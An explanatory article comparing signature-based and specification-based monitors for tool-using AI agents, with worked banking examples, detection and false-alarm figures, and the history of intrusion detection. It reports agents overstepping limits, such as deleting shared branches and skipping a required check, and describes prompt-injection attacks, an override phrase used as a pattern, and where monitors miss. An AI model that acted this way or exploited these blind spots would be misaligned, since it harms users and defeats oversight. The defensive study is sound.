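# Specification-based and signature-based monitoring of AI agents

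## What do the two kinds of monitor check?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are pieces of software that read a mailbox, look up an account, run code or move money. A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as `send_money` with an account number and an amount. The model reads the result that the tool returns, then chooses its next call. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test environment for such agents that researchers still use in 2026. Its banking part gives the agent 11 tools and 16 jobs, one of which is to pay a bill that the user has saved as a text file.

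A trace is the ordered record of the user's messages, the agent's messages, the tool calls and the tool results in a single run. A monitor is a program that reads traces, either while the agent works or afterwards, and raises an alarm or blocks an action. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed thousands of recorded traces through monitors that had no access to the model's internal reasoning. Such a monitor can tell a good run from a bad one only if the difference appears in the trace.

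One of the two reasons agents go wrong is that an outsider misdirects them. A language model receives everything as text and, as Debenedetti and colleagues explain, has no formal way to tell instructions from data. An attacker can therefore try to control an agent by planting an instruction in an email or web page, which is called prompt injection. In the banking part of AgentDojo, for example, one of the attacker's goals is to make the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

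Agents also misbehave when no outsider is involved. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models (ABC News, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, 2026). A month later it added four incidents involving financial, medical and government data (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). OpenAI rated two of them critical and took months to discover or disclose them. A monitor may find no foreign text in the trace when the bad decision is the agent's own, whereas a prompt injection leaves some.

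### The two designs

Nobody has a list of all the harmful traces an agent could produce, so a monitor's author has to describe some other set of traces and hope that it closely matches the harmful ones.

In a signature monitor, that other set consists of known attacks. Each signature describes one such attack, and K is the set of traces that match at least one signature. The monitor raises an alarm on every trace in K and on no others. People write some signatures by hand and let software learn others from examples. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark built on AgentDojo, includes three learned filters, which it describes as classifiers fine-tuned from DeBERTa, a small language model, to detect prompt injection. No one can write out K for such a classifier, but the classifier is still a description of attacks.

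In a specification monitor, the author instead describes permitted behaviour. P is the set of traces that the specification permits, and the monitor raises an alarm on any trace outside P.

| | Raises an alarm on | Misses | Raises false alarms on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature monitor | K | harmful traces outside K | harmless traces inside K |
| Specification monitor | everything outside P | harmful traces inside P | harmless traces outside P |

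In theory, one can turn either design into the other by defining P as everything outside K. In practice, they differ in how they handle a trace that the monitor's author didn't anticipate. A signature monitor lets the trace pass because it matches no signature. A specification monitor raises an alarm because the trace isn't in the description of permitted behaviour, whether it is a new attack or a new and legitimate way of doing the job. Signature monitors are therefore likely to err by missing attacks, and specification monitors by raising false alarms. How strongly real monitors show this pattern has to be measured.

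Real specifications also cover less than the definition suggests. A rule about payments restricts only payments, so its P includes every trace without a payment, even one in which the agent mails the account history to a stranger. A specification monitor is as permissive as a signature monitor for actions that the rule does not mention.

An alarm from a specification monitor does not prove an attack either. In *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) applies the vocabulary of computer security to agents and stresses that a deviation from policy is not automatically an intrusion and does not establish compromise or intent. He also considers incomplete records, whereas the sets H, K and P assume a complete one. If the log that should hold a required approval had a gap at the time, the monitor cannot determine whether anyone gave the approval. Brömme would have it report "unknown"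 rather than decide whether the trace complies with the policy.

### A banking agent

Kekatos and colleagues describe two AgentDojo runs in which the agent makes the same three calls: `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` to look up past transactions, and `send_money`. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the agent sends the money to the supplier's account number, which the lookup returned. In the attacked run, an email tells the agent to "pay the March difference". The lookup returns the same history, but the agent sends the money to an account number that appears only in the email. The last call alone is not enough to tell the two runs apart.

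A signature for this agent might target the standard attack in AgentDojo, a planted message telling the agent that it must carry out the attacker's task before the user's. The signature could be *a tool result contains an order to do another task first, and a `send_money` call follows*. The specification from Kekatos and colleagues, put in words, is that *the agent may send money only to a payee who appears as a sender or recipient in account data the agent has already looked up*.

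If an email asks for the March difference without telling the agent to do another task first, the signature does not match. The agent sends the money, and the signature monitor misses a harmful run. The specification monitor catches it because the attacker's account is not in the transaction history. But if the user hires a new supplier and asks the agent to pay the first invoice, that payee is not in the history either. The specification monitor then raises a false alarm, while the signature monitor correctly raises no alarm.

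A few more invented runs fill in the remaining errors:

| Run | Harmful? | Signature monitor | Specification monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays a known supplier's invoice | No | Silent | Silent |
| Agent pays a stranger's account named in a planted email | Yes | Silent (miss) | Alarm |
| Agent pays a new supplier's first invoice at the user's request | No | Silent | Alarm (false) |
| Agent reads a fraud warning that quotes the old attack, then pays the rent | No | Alarm (false) | Silent |
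| Known supplier plants a request, and the agent pays a settled invoice again | Yes | Silent (miss) | Silent (miss) |

Neither monitor catches the last run, even if both are used together, because the payee is genuine and the wording is new. Catching it would require another rule, perhaps one that ties each payment to an unpaid invoice.

The example also depends on an unstated decision about whether H includes runs in which the attack fails. Agents often ignore the text an attacker plants. Kekatos and colleagues used recordings of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in which 6,680 runs contained an attack and the attacker reached the goal in 1,931. A signature monitor that recognised every planted text would raise an alarm on all 6,680, including the 4,749 in which the attack failed. If H contains only the runs in which the attacker succeeded, those 4,749 are false alarms, though a bank's security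 staff would probably still want to hear about them. Two studies that define H differently can report very different numbers for the same monitor.

### Unusual and forbidden

Anomaly detection, a third design, is easy to confuse with specification-based monitoring because both raise an alarm when behaviour departs from a description. An anomaly detector learns what is usual from past behaviour, whereas a specification's author states what is allowed.

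Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, built a simple anomaly detector. They recorded the requests that Unix programs made to the operating system and stored every distinct sequence of ten consecutive requests. The detector then counted any sequence missing from the store as a mismatch. They distinguished normal behaviour from legal behaviour. A program that runs out of disk space may execute error-handling code that it hardly ever uses, which is legal but not normal, and they wanted their detector to flag it. A monitor that checks against a specification permitting that code would not flag it.

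Normal behavior also varies from place to place. Hofmeyr and colleagues collected sequences from the same printing program under the same operating system at two universities. The two collections shared only 141 sequences, which made up 40 percent of one and 29 percent of the other, although the program was allowed to do the same things at both universities.

Researchers at the time disagreed about which description was better. Sekar, Bowen and Segal (1999), in *On Preventing Intrusions by Process Behavior Monitoring*, objected that anomaly detectors raise false alarms on permissible behaviour they have not yet learned, and preferred specifications written by an expert. Hofmeyr and colleagues had already argued that writing a specification takes special knowledge of the program, is prone to the same mistakes as writing the program, and lets through behaviour that is permitted but unusual.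 Their own results partly support both sides. Their detector raised about one false alarm per 100 print jobs. Some came from people printing a file through a link to it, which is rare but harmless, as Sekar and colleagues would predict. Others came from real faults that an administrator would want to know about, such as a print job so large that it filled the disk.

The rule about known payees flags unfamiliar payees, as an anomaly detector might, but it is still a specification because a person wrote it. The agent's history only shows which payees are known. Suppose the agent pays a new payee every day for a month. An anomaly detector that learns from that month will treat payments to new payees as normal and stop raising alarms, while the specification monitor will keep raising them. An attacker can cause this kind of learning deliberately, and Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the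 Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* lists this weakness among the problems of anomaly detection.

Anomaly detection is the oldest of the three ideas. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultant's study of one customer's computer logs, assumes that one can establish "normal" ranges for how people use a computer and look for departures from them. The study distinguishes outsiders who break in, insiders who reach data they aren't allowed to access, and authorised users who abuse their access. It also describes the masquerader, who uses someone else's valid password. An agent controlled by a prompt injection looks much like a masquerader, while an agent that misuses its tools on its own initiative looks like an authorised user abusing their access. Anderson expected the authorised user to be harder to catch, and thought that no statistical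 method would detect small abuses such as retrieving two extra records.

Signature-based monitoring came a few years later, usually under the name of misuse detection. *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter, credits a prototype that the US Navy funded in 1985 as the first system to combine statistical techniques with rules. It gives the most prominence to Dorothy Denning's paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which appeared in 1986 and then in a journal in 1987. Specification-based monitoring came last. In *Automated detection of vulnerabilities in privileged programs by execution monitoring*, Ko, Fink and Levitt (1994) wanted to avoid ad hoc descriptions of misuse, so they checked Unix programs against written statements of their proper behaviour. Ko (1995) explained in *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* that misuse detection requires a defender to know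 a weakness before catching anyone who exploits it, and that such weaknesses are subtle and hard to find.

### Four rates

To compare monitors one needs four quantities, and two of them are constantly mixed up.

- The **detection rate** is the share of harmful runs on which the monitor raises an alarm.
- The **false alarm rate** is the share of harmless runs on which the monitor raises an alarm.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are true. Axelsson calls it the Bayesian detection rate.
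- The **base rate** is the share of all runs that are harmful.

An evaluation can also count single events, such as tool calls, instead of whole runs. Per-event and per-run rates are not comparable, because a long run gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm.

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that raise an alarm, which is different from the share of alarms that are false. For the trial of the known-payee specification on the GPT-4o banking recordings, Kekatos and colleagues report alarms on 403 of 576 successful attacks, a detection rate of 70 percent, and on 6 of 25 harmless runs, a false alarm rate of 24 percent. (With only 25 harmless runs, the false alarm rate is a rough estimate, and their 95 percent interval is 11.5 to 43.4 percent.) Of the 409 alarms raised on these runs, 6 were false, or about 1.5 percent.

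Even specialists misuse the term "false alarm rate". Axelsson correctly defines it as the probability of an alarm when there is no intrusion, but elsewhere in the same article he writes of a 50 percent false alarm rate among 100 alarms, meaning that half of the alarms are false.

The 1.5 percent is so low because harmful runs make up 96 percent of this sample. Researchers fill their test sets with attacks because they want to study attacks. Nearly all the payments a bank's agent handles would be honest, so most of the same monitor's alarms would be false there, even with the same detection rate and false alarm rate.

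## How does a monitor recognise a known attack?

A signature is based on an attack that somebody has already seen. Snort, a free program that Martin Roesch created in 1998 and Cisco now develops, is a simple example. It reads packets, the small blocks of data that computers exchange over a network, and compares each one with a list of rules.

Roesch (1999), in *Snort*, explained how to write a rule for a new attack. The analyst runs the attack program against a machine on a test network and has Snort record the traffic between them. The analyst then searches the recording for a feature that distinguishes the attack and writes a rule to match it. In Roesch's example, an attack on a mail server, the feature is a few bytes of machine code followed by the name of the program the attacker wants to start. Once users install the rule, their copies of Snort check every packet against it.

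Choosing the feature takes the most judgement. Some of what the attack program sent in any one recording is incidental. Attacks like the one in Roesch's example contain long stretches of filler bytes, and the amount of filler can differ from one attack to the next. If an analyst copies all the filler into the rule, the rule may match little besides the original recording.

### One rule, field by field

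This harmless rule, a variation on an example in a Snort guide on Mintlify, watches what visitors send to a web server:

`alert tcp any any -> 192.168.1.1 80 (msg:"Test word seen"; content:"attack"; sid:1000001; rev:1;)`

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `alert` | What Snort does when a packet matches. Other rules block the packet or let it pass. |
| `tcp` | The protocol, which is the convention the two machines use to exchange data |
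| `any any` | The sender's address and port, here unrestricted |
| `->` | The direction of travel. `<>` would cover both directions. |
| `192.168.1.1 80` | The receiving machine and its port. Web servers usually listen on port 80. |
| `msg:"Test word seen"` | The text that an administrator reads in the alarm |
| `content:"attack"` | The letters that the packet must contain |
| `sid:1000001` | The rule's identification number |
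| `rev:1` | The rule's version |

The message, the number and the version are labels for the people who manage the rules and, as a Packt textbook chapter explains, have no direct effect on detection. Everything else in a rule is a condition, and a packet has to meet all of them before Snort acts. Searching for text takes the most computing time, so Snort, as Roesch describes it, does that last and skips it if the packet is addressed to a machine the rule doesn't cover.

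If the server belongs to a hospital, this rule raises an alarm whenever a visitor searches the site for "heart attack".

### Broad and narrow signatures

An analyst could narrow the rule by requiring the word to appear in the requested web address. One example in Cisco's *Understand Snort3 Rules* does this with the word "malicious". Each added condition shrinks the set of packets that match.

A broader version of a signature matches every trace that the narrow version matches, so it catches the same attacks and repeats the same false alarms, and it may add more of both. Axelsson criticises signature detectors in general because their designers can easily trade detection rate against false alarm rate by changing how general a signature is. He gives the example of calling everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also Rudolph the reindeer. A detection rate is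 therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

The ideal feature for a rule to match is one that the attack needs and that harmless traffic hardly ever contains. Roesch points out that attacks on web servers are generally visible in the first thirty to fifty bytes of a packet, so a rule that searches only those bytes saves work and misses few attacks. The same restriction would be a mistake for the mail server attack, because its code can appear at different places in the packet.

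The signature for the banking agent involves the same choice. Without its second condition, the `send_money` call, it would also match runs in which the agent reads the planted order and ignores it. If it required the exact wording of AgentDojo's standard attack, it would match fewer fraud warnings but also fewer attacks.

### Text patterns and trained classifiers

For agents, the nearest equivalent of a Snort rule is a text pattern, such as "ignore your previous instructions", that the monitor searches for in every tool result. Such patterns are readable, and people can add a new one in minutes. But legitimate documents contain instructions too. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false alarm rate of 5.7 percent for a set of defences that screens the documents an agent retrieves. Most of the false alarms came from legitimate text that resembled instructions,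 such as technical documentation describing system commands.

A trained classifier replaces the hand-written pattern. Its developers label texts by whether they contain prompt injections, then train a small language model until its scores separate the two groups. The monitor raises an alarm when a text's score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold broadens the signature without anyone having to rewrite it.

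Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how often fifteen of these classifiers raise alarms on harmless tool results. To obtain results known to be harmless, Liu executed the correct tool calls that come with AgentDojo and with τ-bench, a simulation of customer service at a retailer and an airline, with no attack present and no language model involved. This gave 339 results from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. At the classifiers' default thresholds, false alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90 percent. Liu also planted attacks, including those from BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions, and measured the detection rate with each threshold set so that only 1 percent of harmless inputs raised an alarm.

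| Classifier | False alarm rate, AgentDojo | False alarm rate, τ-bench | Detection rate, AgentDojo | Detection rate, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 37.7% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The developers of two of the fifteen classifiers publish enough about their training data to explain the scores: each classifier does well on inputs that resemble the ones it trained on. PIGuard's data include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, some with planted instructions and some without. Horizon-Labs drew on five public collections of instructions planted in documents and tool results, and Liu found no attack text from any of his benchmarks in those collections.

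These false alarm rates apply to single tool results, and a job usually involves several. If the monitor stops a job at the first alarm, ProtectAI v2 would stop 69.1 percent of AgentDojo's harmless jobs. This is close to the roughly 71 percent expected if alarms were independent, given an average of 3.5 tool results per job (1 − (1 − 0.301)^3.5). Horizon-Labs would stop none, although zero alarms in 339 trials is still compatible with a true rate of almost 1 percent. Both benchmarks are simulations with tidy records, and Liu expects real tool results to be messier.

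### Is a trained classifier a signature?

There are good reasons not to call a trained classifier signature-based. Nobody has written down what it matches, and it catches attacks that its developers never showed it. Liu's results suggest that it doesn't store attacks at all. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench's product names. PIGuard caught 52.1 percent of the tool results carrying one of those 53, and 55.8 percent of those carrying one of the other nine. A store of known attacks should have done better on the familiar ones. Developers also train a classifier on harmless text, so it learns to tell attacks from harmless text, whereas a Snort rule describes only the attack.

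However, the classifier learns about harm only from examples of attacks. PIGuard's training data included the 53 instructions only as short prompts, which did not help it detect them inside a shop's records. On BIPIA, where the surrounding material resembled its training data, it caught 95 percent of attacks whose wording was not in that data. It seems to have learned how documents containing injections look, which is still a description of known attacks, though a more general one. Developers also fix a miss much as a Snort analyst would, by collecting examples of what got through.

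The second view is more useful for a comparison with specifications. These classifiers are not trained on any description of what a particular user has asked the agent to do or what the agent may do with the user's money. Signature monitors generally let unfamiliar inputs pass, but a classifier can flag them, because it scores every input and the score can fall on either side of the threshold even when the input is unlike anything in its training data. In one AgentDojo job, the agent changes a password and the tool replies "Password updated." PIGuard gives this reply a score of 1.00, the highest possible.

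Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined what such scores depend on. They studied probes, very small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and so have access to more than the trace. Developers usually train a probe only on attacked runs, with the moment just after the agent reads an injection as the positive example and the run's other moments as negative ones. They showed that one can pass the usual test for these probes without looking at the model or the text. Seven numbers, describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the prompt and tool results, were enough to rank an attacked moment above a harmless one 96 to 98 percent of the time in familiar applications.

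They then added harmless examples that closely resembled the attacks. One kind was the same moment of the same job without the injection, and another was a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They kept the type of classifier fixed and compared the two sets of training data on six models. In applications that the probes had trained on, the median false alarm rate fell from 59 to 17 percent on the moments without an injection, and from 95 to 11 percent on the harmless notices. On ordinary instructions to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, it fell from 81 to 33 percent, even though no probe had trained on such instructions. But in applications that were new to the probe, the share of attacks it caught when they came as plain text, without the usual formatting, also fell, from 89 to 58 percent at the default threshold.

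### Language models with a list of misbehaviour

A developer can describe known kinds of misbehaviour in plain language and ask a general language model whether a tool call fits one of them, instead of training a classifier. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a monitor for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The monitor decides on tool calls that a user would otherwise have to approve by hand. Its prompt contains more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, sending internal data outside an organisation, disabling logs, and searching password stores for a working password.

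Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents went too far, and it tuned the monitor to detect that kind of behaviour. In one incident, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent deleted branches on the shared server. The corresponding rule is far broader than anything in Snort, because the language model has to predict what a command would do before it can determine whether the rule applies.

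Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. A fast first stage, instructed to block when in doubt, flagged 8.5 percent of the harmless calls. A second stage re-examined the flagged calls with step-by-step reasoning and cut the false alarm rate to 0.4 percent. But adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Both miss rates are rough because the sample is so small.

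The list of rules is a signature, but the prompt also contains something closer to a specification. The monitor first compares a tool call with the rules and a short list of exceptions, then checks whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

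Some prompted monitors have no list of attacks. Liu gave two general language models the user's request and a tool result, and asked whether the result was trying to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The models raised false alarms on 4.4 and 5.4 percent of τ-bench's harmless tool results. Liu's question is about the user's wishes, so it is closer to a specification than to a signature. A prompted language model can belong to either design, depending on what its developers put in the prompt.

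### Keeping signatures up to date

Axelsson lists the need for frequent updates among the drawbacks of signature databases. Talos, Cisco's security research group, does much of that work for Snort. Cisco Talos' *Talos Rules 2026-01-13* (2026) added rules for newly announced weaknesses, and *Talos Rules 2026-01-15* (2026) added more two days later. Volunteers also write rules. Roesch describes two attacks in 1999 for which Snort rules were available, one within a few hours and the other on the same day.

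Distributing a rule can take much longer than writing it. According to *Managing Rules*, paying subscribers can download the official Snort rules on release, while registered users who pay nothing wait 30 days. In 2005 the wait was 120 hours, according to *Registered Users Rules*, a message to the Snort mailing list (Roesch, 2005). The delay is a commercial decision, since the rules already exist. A downloaded rule may also be inactive, because Talos ships some of its new rules switched off and an administrator has to enable them.

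Until the rule is in place, the attack lies outside K, and the monitor raises no alarm unless an older signature is broad enough to cover it. This gap begins with the first use of the attack, which may come long before anyone notices the attack.

The companies that run agents hold many of the new examples. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the process it set up in September 2026 to track and publish cases of misbehaviour. The company also tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Some of its incidents took months to come to light, and nobody could write signatures for them until then.

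Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one update of an agent monitor. Over two weeks, the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real programming sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the monitor on attacks it had withheld. The updated monitor caught about half of the attacks it had missed before. Across the shared and withheld attacks, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

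It also missed about 2 percent of the attacks it used to catch. Adding an alert rule to Snort doesn't cause this kind of loss, because the older rules still match whatever they matched before. Retraining a classifier or changing a prompt can alter the verdict on any input, so the maintainers have to rerun all the old attacks and the harmless traffic after each update. Anthropic did not report false alarm rates from before and after the change, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from simply blocking more.

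## How does a monitor decide that an action is permitted?

In *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in Distributed Systems* (1997), Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt wrote specifications for 15 Unix programs. These programs ran with an administrator's privileges, so a flaw in any of them could give an intruder control of the machine.

The finger daemon tells other computers who is logged in. To do this, it has to start one other program, called `finger`, and read a few status files, and the specification permits little else. In 1988 an Internet worm sent finger daemons a request that was too long for the memory meant to hold it, and the overflow made the daemons start a command shell. A monitor with this specification would raise an alarm because the shell is not `finger`, even if the person who wrote the specification didn't know about the overflow.

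The program rdist, which keeps copies of files identical on several machines, needs a subtler rule. It writes the new contents to a temporary file, sets that file's permissions, and renames it. *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in a Distributed System* (Ko, 1996) explains that anyone who can write to a Unix directory can delete a file there and create another with the same name. An attacker can therefore replace the temporary file with a link to the system's shell just before rdist sets the permissions. Rdist then changes the shell's permissions, and the attacker can run it as an administrator.

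Rdist makes only its usual requests during this attack, so a list of permitted requests would not detect it. The specification instead lets rdist change permissions only on files that it created. The system logs rdist changing the permissions of the shell, which it did not create, so the monitor reports a violation. The rule doesn't mention links, temporary files or timing. Ko derived such rules from the program's purpose, the system's security policy and general security principles. The example shows that a rule can work without describing a flaw, but because Ko already knew about the rdist flaw, it doesn't show that someone unaware of the flaw would have written the rule.

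### Parsing a trace

A grammar defines which sequences of words are sentences, and a parser checks whether a given sequence is one of them. Ko treated the operations in a program's log as words and the permitted runs as sentences. In simplified notation, part of a grammar for rdist looks like this:

```
run  → (nothing)  |  step run
step → create(f)     and add f to Created
step → chmod(f)      if f is in Created
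```

The operation `chmod` changes a file's permissions. The log `create(tmp)`, `chmod(tmp)` parses, but the log `create(tmp)`, `chmod(shell)` fails at its second operation because no line of the grammar produces `chmod(shell)`. The monitor then reports `chmod(shell)`.

Ko added variables like `Created`, which an ordinary grammar lacks, because the same operation can be legitimate for one file and a violation for another. He also needed to parse several programs' logs together, since two programs that each behave correctly can damage the password file by editing it at the same time. He called the result a parallel environment grammar.

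### What a monitor can enforce

Ko's monitor read logs, so it reported a violation after the event. A monitor that sees each step before it happens can stop the program instead. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies such a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps of the current run. Any such policy has to meet three conditions:

- **It judges each run separately.** A program complies exactly when every run it can produce is acceptable.
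- **No later step repairs a violation.** If an unfinished run is unacceptable, so is every run that begins with it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't wait for a repair.
- **Every violation appears after finitely many steps.** If a run is unacceptable, some finite beginning of it is already unacceptable.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties in program verification. Informally, they require that some definite bad thing never happens. Schneider describes them with automata, which consist of states and of transitions between them. This automaton enforces "no payment before approval":

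| State | `approve` | `pay` | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Move to Approved | No transition | Stay |
| Approved | Stay | Stay | Stay |

The monitor feeds each proposed call to the automaton and allows it only if the automaton has a transition for that call from its current state. For example, the monitor allows the sequence `read_inbox`, `approve`, `pay`, but in the sequence `read_inbox`, `pay` it blocks the payment.

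As it stands, one approval covers every later payment. Having the automaton return to Waiting after each payment would fix that, but approval of $50 for a plumber would still cover $5,000 for a stranger. The state must therefore include the approved payee and amount. Schneider adds variables to his automata for such purposes, much as Ko added them to his grammars.

Some reasonable policies fail the conditions. Suppose a bank forbids its agent to reveal to outsiders whether a customer is in debt. In one run, the agent reads a customer's balance and then emails a courier to ask for delivery on Tuesday. The email reveals the debt if the agent chooses Tuesday for debtors and Wednesday for everyone else, but it reveals nothing if the agent chooses Tuesday for everyone. Both cases produce the same trace and differ only in what the agent writes in other runs, so no monitor of a single run can enforce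 this policy.

The bank could instead forbid all emails to outsiders once the agent has read a balance. A two-state automaton is enough to enforce this rule, but the rule also blocks emails that reveal nothing. Schneider observes that monitors meant to prevent information leaks enforce some stricter policy of this kind.

The rule "Every customer who pays receives the service" fails for another reason. However long a customer has waited, the service could still arrive, so the monitor never reaches a step where it has to intervene. A monitor that only raises alarms can do slightly better, because it can report at the end of a run that the customer paid and received nothing.

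### What a rule can refer to

Rules for agents differ in how much a monitor has to record in order to check them. Here is one payment rule of each kind, where p is the payee and x the amount in dollars:

| The rule refers to | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| The pending call alone | No single payment may exceed $1,000. | □(pay(p, x) ⇒ x ≤ 1000) |
| Earlier events | The user must already have approved this payee and amount. | □(pay(p, x) ⇒ ◇⁻ approve(p, x)) |
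| Elapsed time | The approval must be at most ten minutes old. | □(pay(p, x) at t ⇒ ◇⁻(approve(p, x) at t′ ∧ t − t′ ≤ 600 s)) |
| Provenance | The payee's account number must not come from a stranger's email. | □(pay(p, x) ⇒ ¬∃e (stranger_email(e) ∧ from(p, e))) |

The symbol □ means "at every step", ◇⁻ "at some earlier step", ⇒ "implies", ∧ "and", ¬ "not", and ∃e "there is an e such that".

A monitor can enforce the $1,000 limit by checking each payment on its own, but an agent can get around the limit by sending $900 five times. A limit on the day's total would stop that, but the monitor would have to remember the earlier payments.

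A monitor can enforce a rule about time only if it can prevent the violation. It can always refuse a payment whose approval has expired. But it can't enforce "the agent must answer every fraud report within ten minutes", because the ten minutes will run out even if it stops the agent. Schneider makes this point about a limit on how long a user waits for a resource. If the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

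Provenance is the hardest of the four to record. The known-payee rule from Kekatos and colleagues avoids most of the difficulty by checking only whether the payee appears in the account data. If the user once paid the stranger, the known-payee rule permits the payment even when the agent copied the account number from the stranger's email, but the provenance rule forbids it.

### Checking the pending call

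Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for rules that take effect while an agent runs. One of their examples concerns transfers to people outside the user's family. Adapted to the banking agent, it becomes:

```
rule @new_payee
trigger send_money
check !is_known_payee
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent proposes a call to `send_money`, AgentSpec pauses the call because it matches the trigger. It then evaluates the check, a short piece of code that returns true or false. The exclamation mark means "not", so the check succeeds when the payee is unknown. If a rule has several checks, all must succeed. When they do, AgentSpec carries out the enforcement, which here means asking the user. The other options are to stop the run, to have the agent's language model reconsider, or to perform a different action chosen in advance.

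A check describes when to intervene, so the language can express both specifications and signatures. A rule that intervenes when a web address is missing from a list of trusted sites is a specification, while one that looks for the deletion command `rm` is a signature. Wang and colleagues based their rules for a programming agent on descriptions of the 25 kinds of risk in the test set, RedCode-Exec, so the rules were mostly closer to signatures.

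Wang and colleagues report that these rules intercepted over 90 percent of risky programs, but by their own counts, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 percent. The figure rises to 91 percent without two categories in which the agent's programs turned out not to contain the flaw in question. They then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless. Every instruction in the test was risky, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms in ordinary programming.

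The paper's rules for a household robot are better examples of specifications. One rule lets the robot pour only onto listed objects, such as houseplants, so it stops before pouring water onto a laptop. With the rules, the robot completed none of the dangerous tasks in ten categories, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. A driving agent using rules from an earlier project obeyed the traffic rules in every scenario tested.

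### Checking earlier events with a solver

Developers extend agents with skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. A skill's documentation often contains rules, but usually nothing enforces them. One Databricks skill tells the agent to stop if the Databricks command-line program is missing or out of date. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent that checked the version, did not get the required result, and carried on. Each command was acceptable by itself, but running them without a successful check first broke the skill's rule.

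VIGIL turns such a rule into a question for a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. It first converts each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and an output. Suppose the trace so far, including the pending payment, is:

1. `approve`, payee = A
2. `read_inbox`
3. `pay`, payee = B

The rule is that a payment to any payee requires an earlier approval of the same payee. In VIGIL's language, this is a precedence rule:

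`prec(action = pay ∧ payee = x, action = approve ∧ payee = x)`

Applied to event 3, the rule requires that event 1 or event 2 be an approval of B. The trace records that event 1 approved A and event 2 only read the inbox. These facts contradict the requirement, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and VIGIL blocks the payment. In general, a trace breaks the rule exactly when F ∧ R is unsatisfiable, where F is the facts and R is the requirement. The solver also identifies a smallest set of conditions that conflicts with the facts, so the operator can see that event 3 is at fault.

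The trace fixes every value, so an ordinary program could evaluate the same condition, but the solver handles every form of rule with one procedure and locates the violation. Besides precedence, the rules include flat prohibitions and required responses. VIGIL can block a call that breaks a prohibition or lacks a precondition, but it judges a required response at the end of the run, consistent with Schneider's result. It measures response deadlines in events rather than seconds.

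VIGIL treats the trace as complete, so it blocks the payment even if the user approved B by telephone. Brömme recommends that a monitor return "unknown" in such cases.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule in a skill's documentation. They compared it with AgentSpec, with Progent, which turns a policy into a list of permitted tool calls, and with a language model that read the whole trace.

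| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 95.8% (69 of 72) | 10.0% (8 of 80) |
| Language model | 66.7% (48 of 72) | 6.3% (5 of 80) |
| Progent | 55.6% (40 of 72) | 58.8% (47 of 80) |
| AgentSpec | 47.2% (34 of 72) | 15.0% (12 of 80) |

The selection of runs favours VIGIL. Li and colleagues counted a run as a violation only if they could identify the broken rule and the responsible events in the trace, and they discarded unclear cases. Many of the rules also concerned earlier events, which they had to approximate for AgentSpec and Progent. Memory of earlier events matters much less on AgentDojo, where a single call is usually enough to identify a violation, and the differences nearly disappear. VIGIL detected 298 of 300 violations there, the language model 297, AgentSpec 290 and Progent 285.

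The decision also depends on a command's arguments. When Li and colleagues removed VIGIL's ability to link the arguments of commands to its rules, its detection rate fell from 95.8 to 63.9 percent. In one violation that even the full system missed, the agent ran a script that wrote an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. Both steps happened inside the script, so the trace contained only one call.

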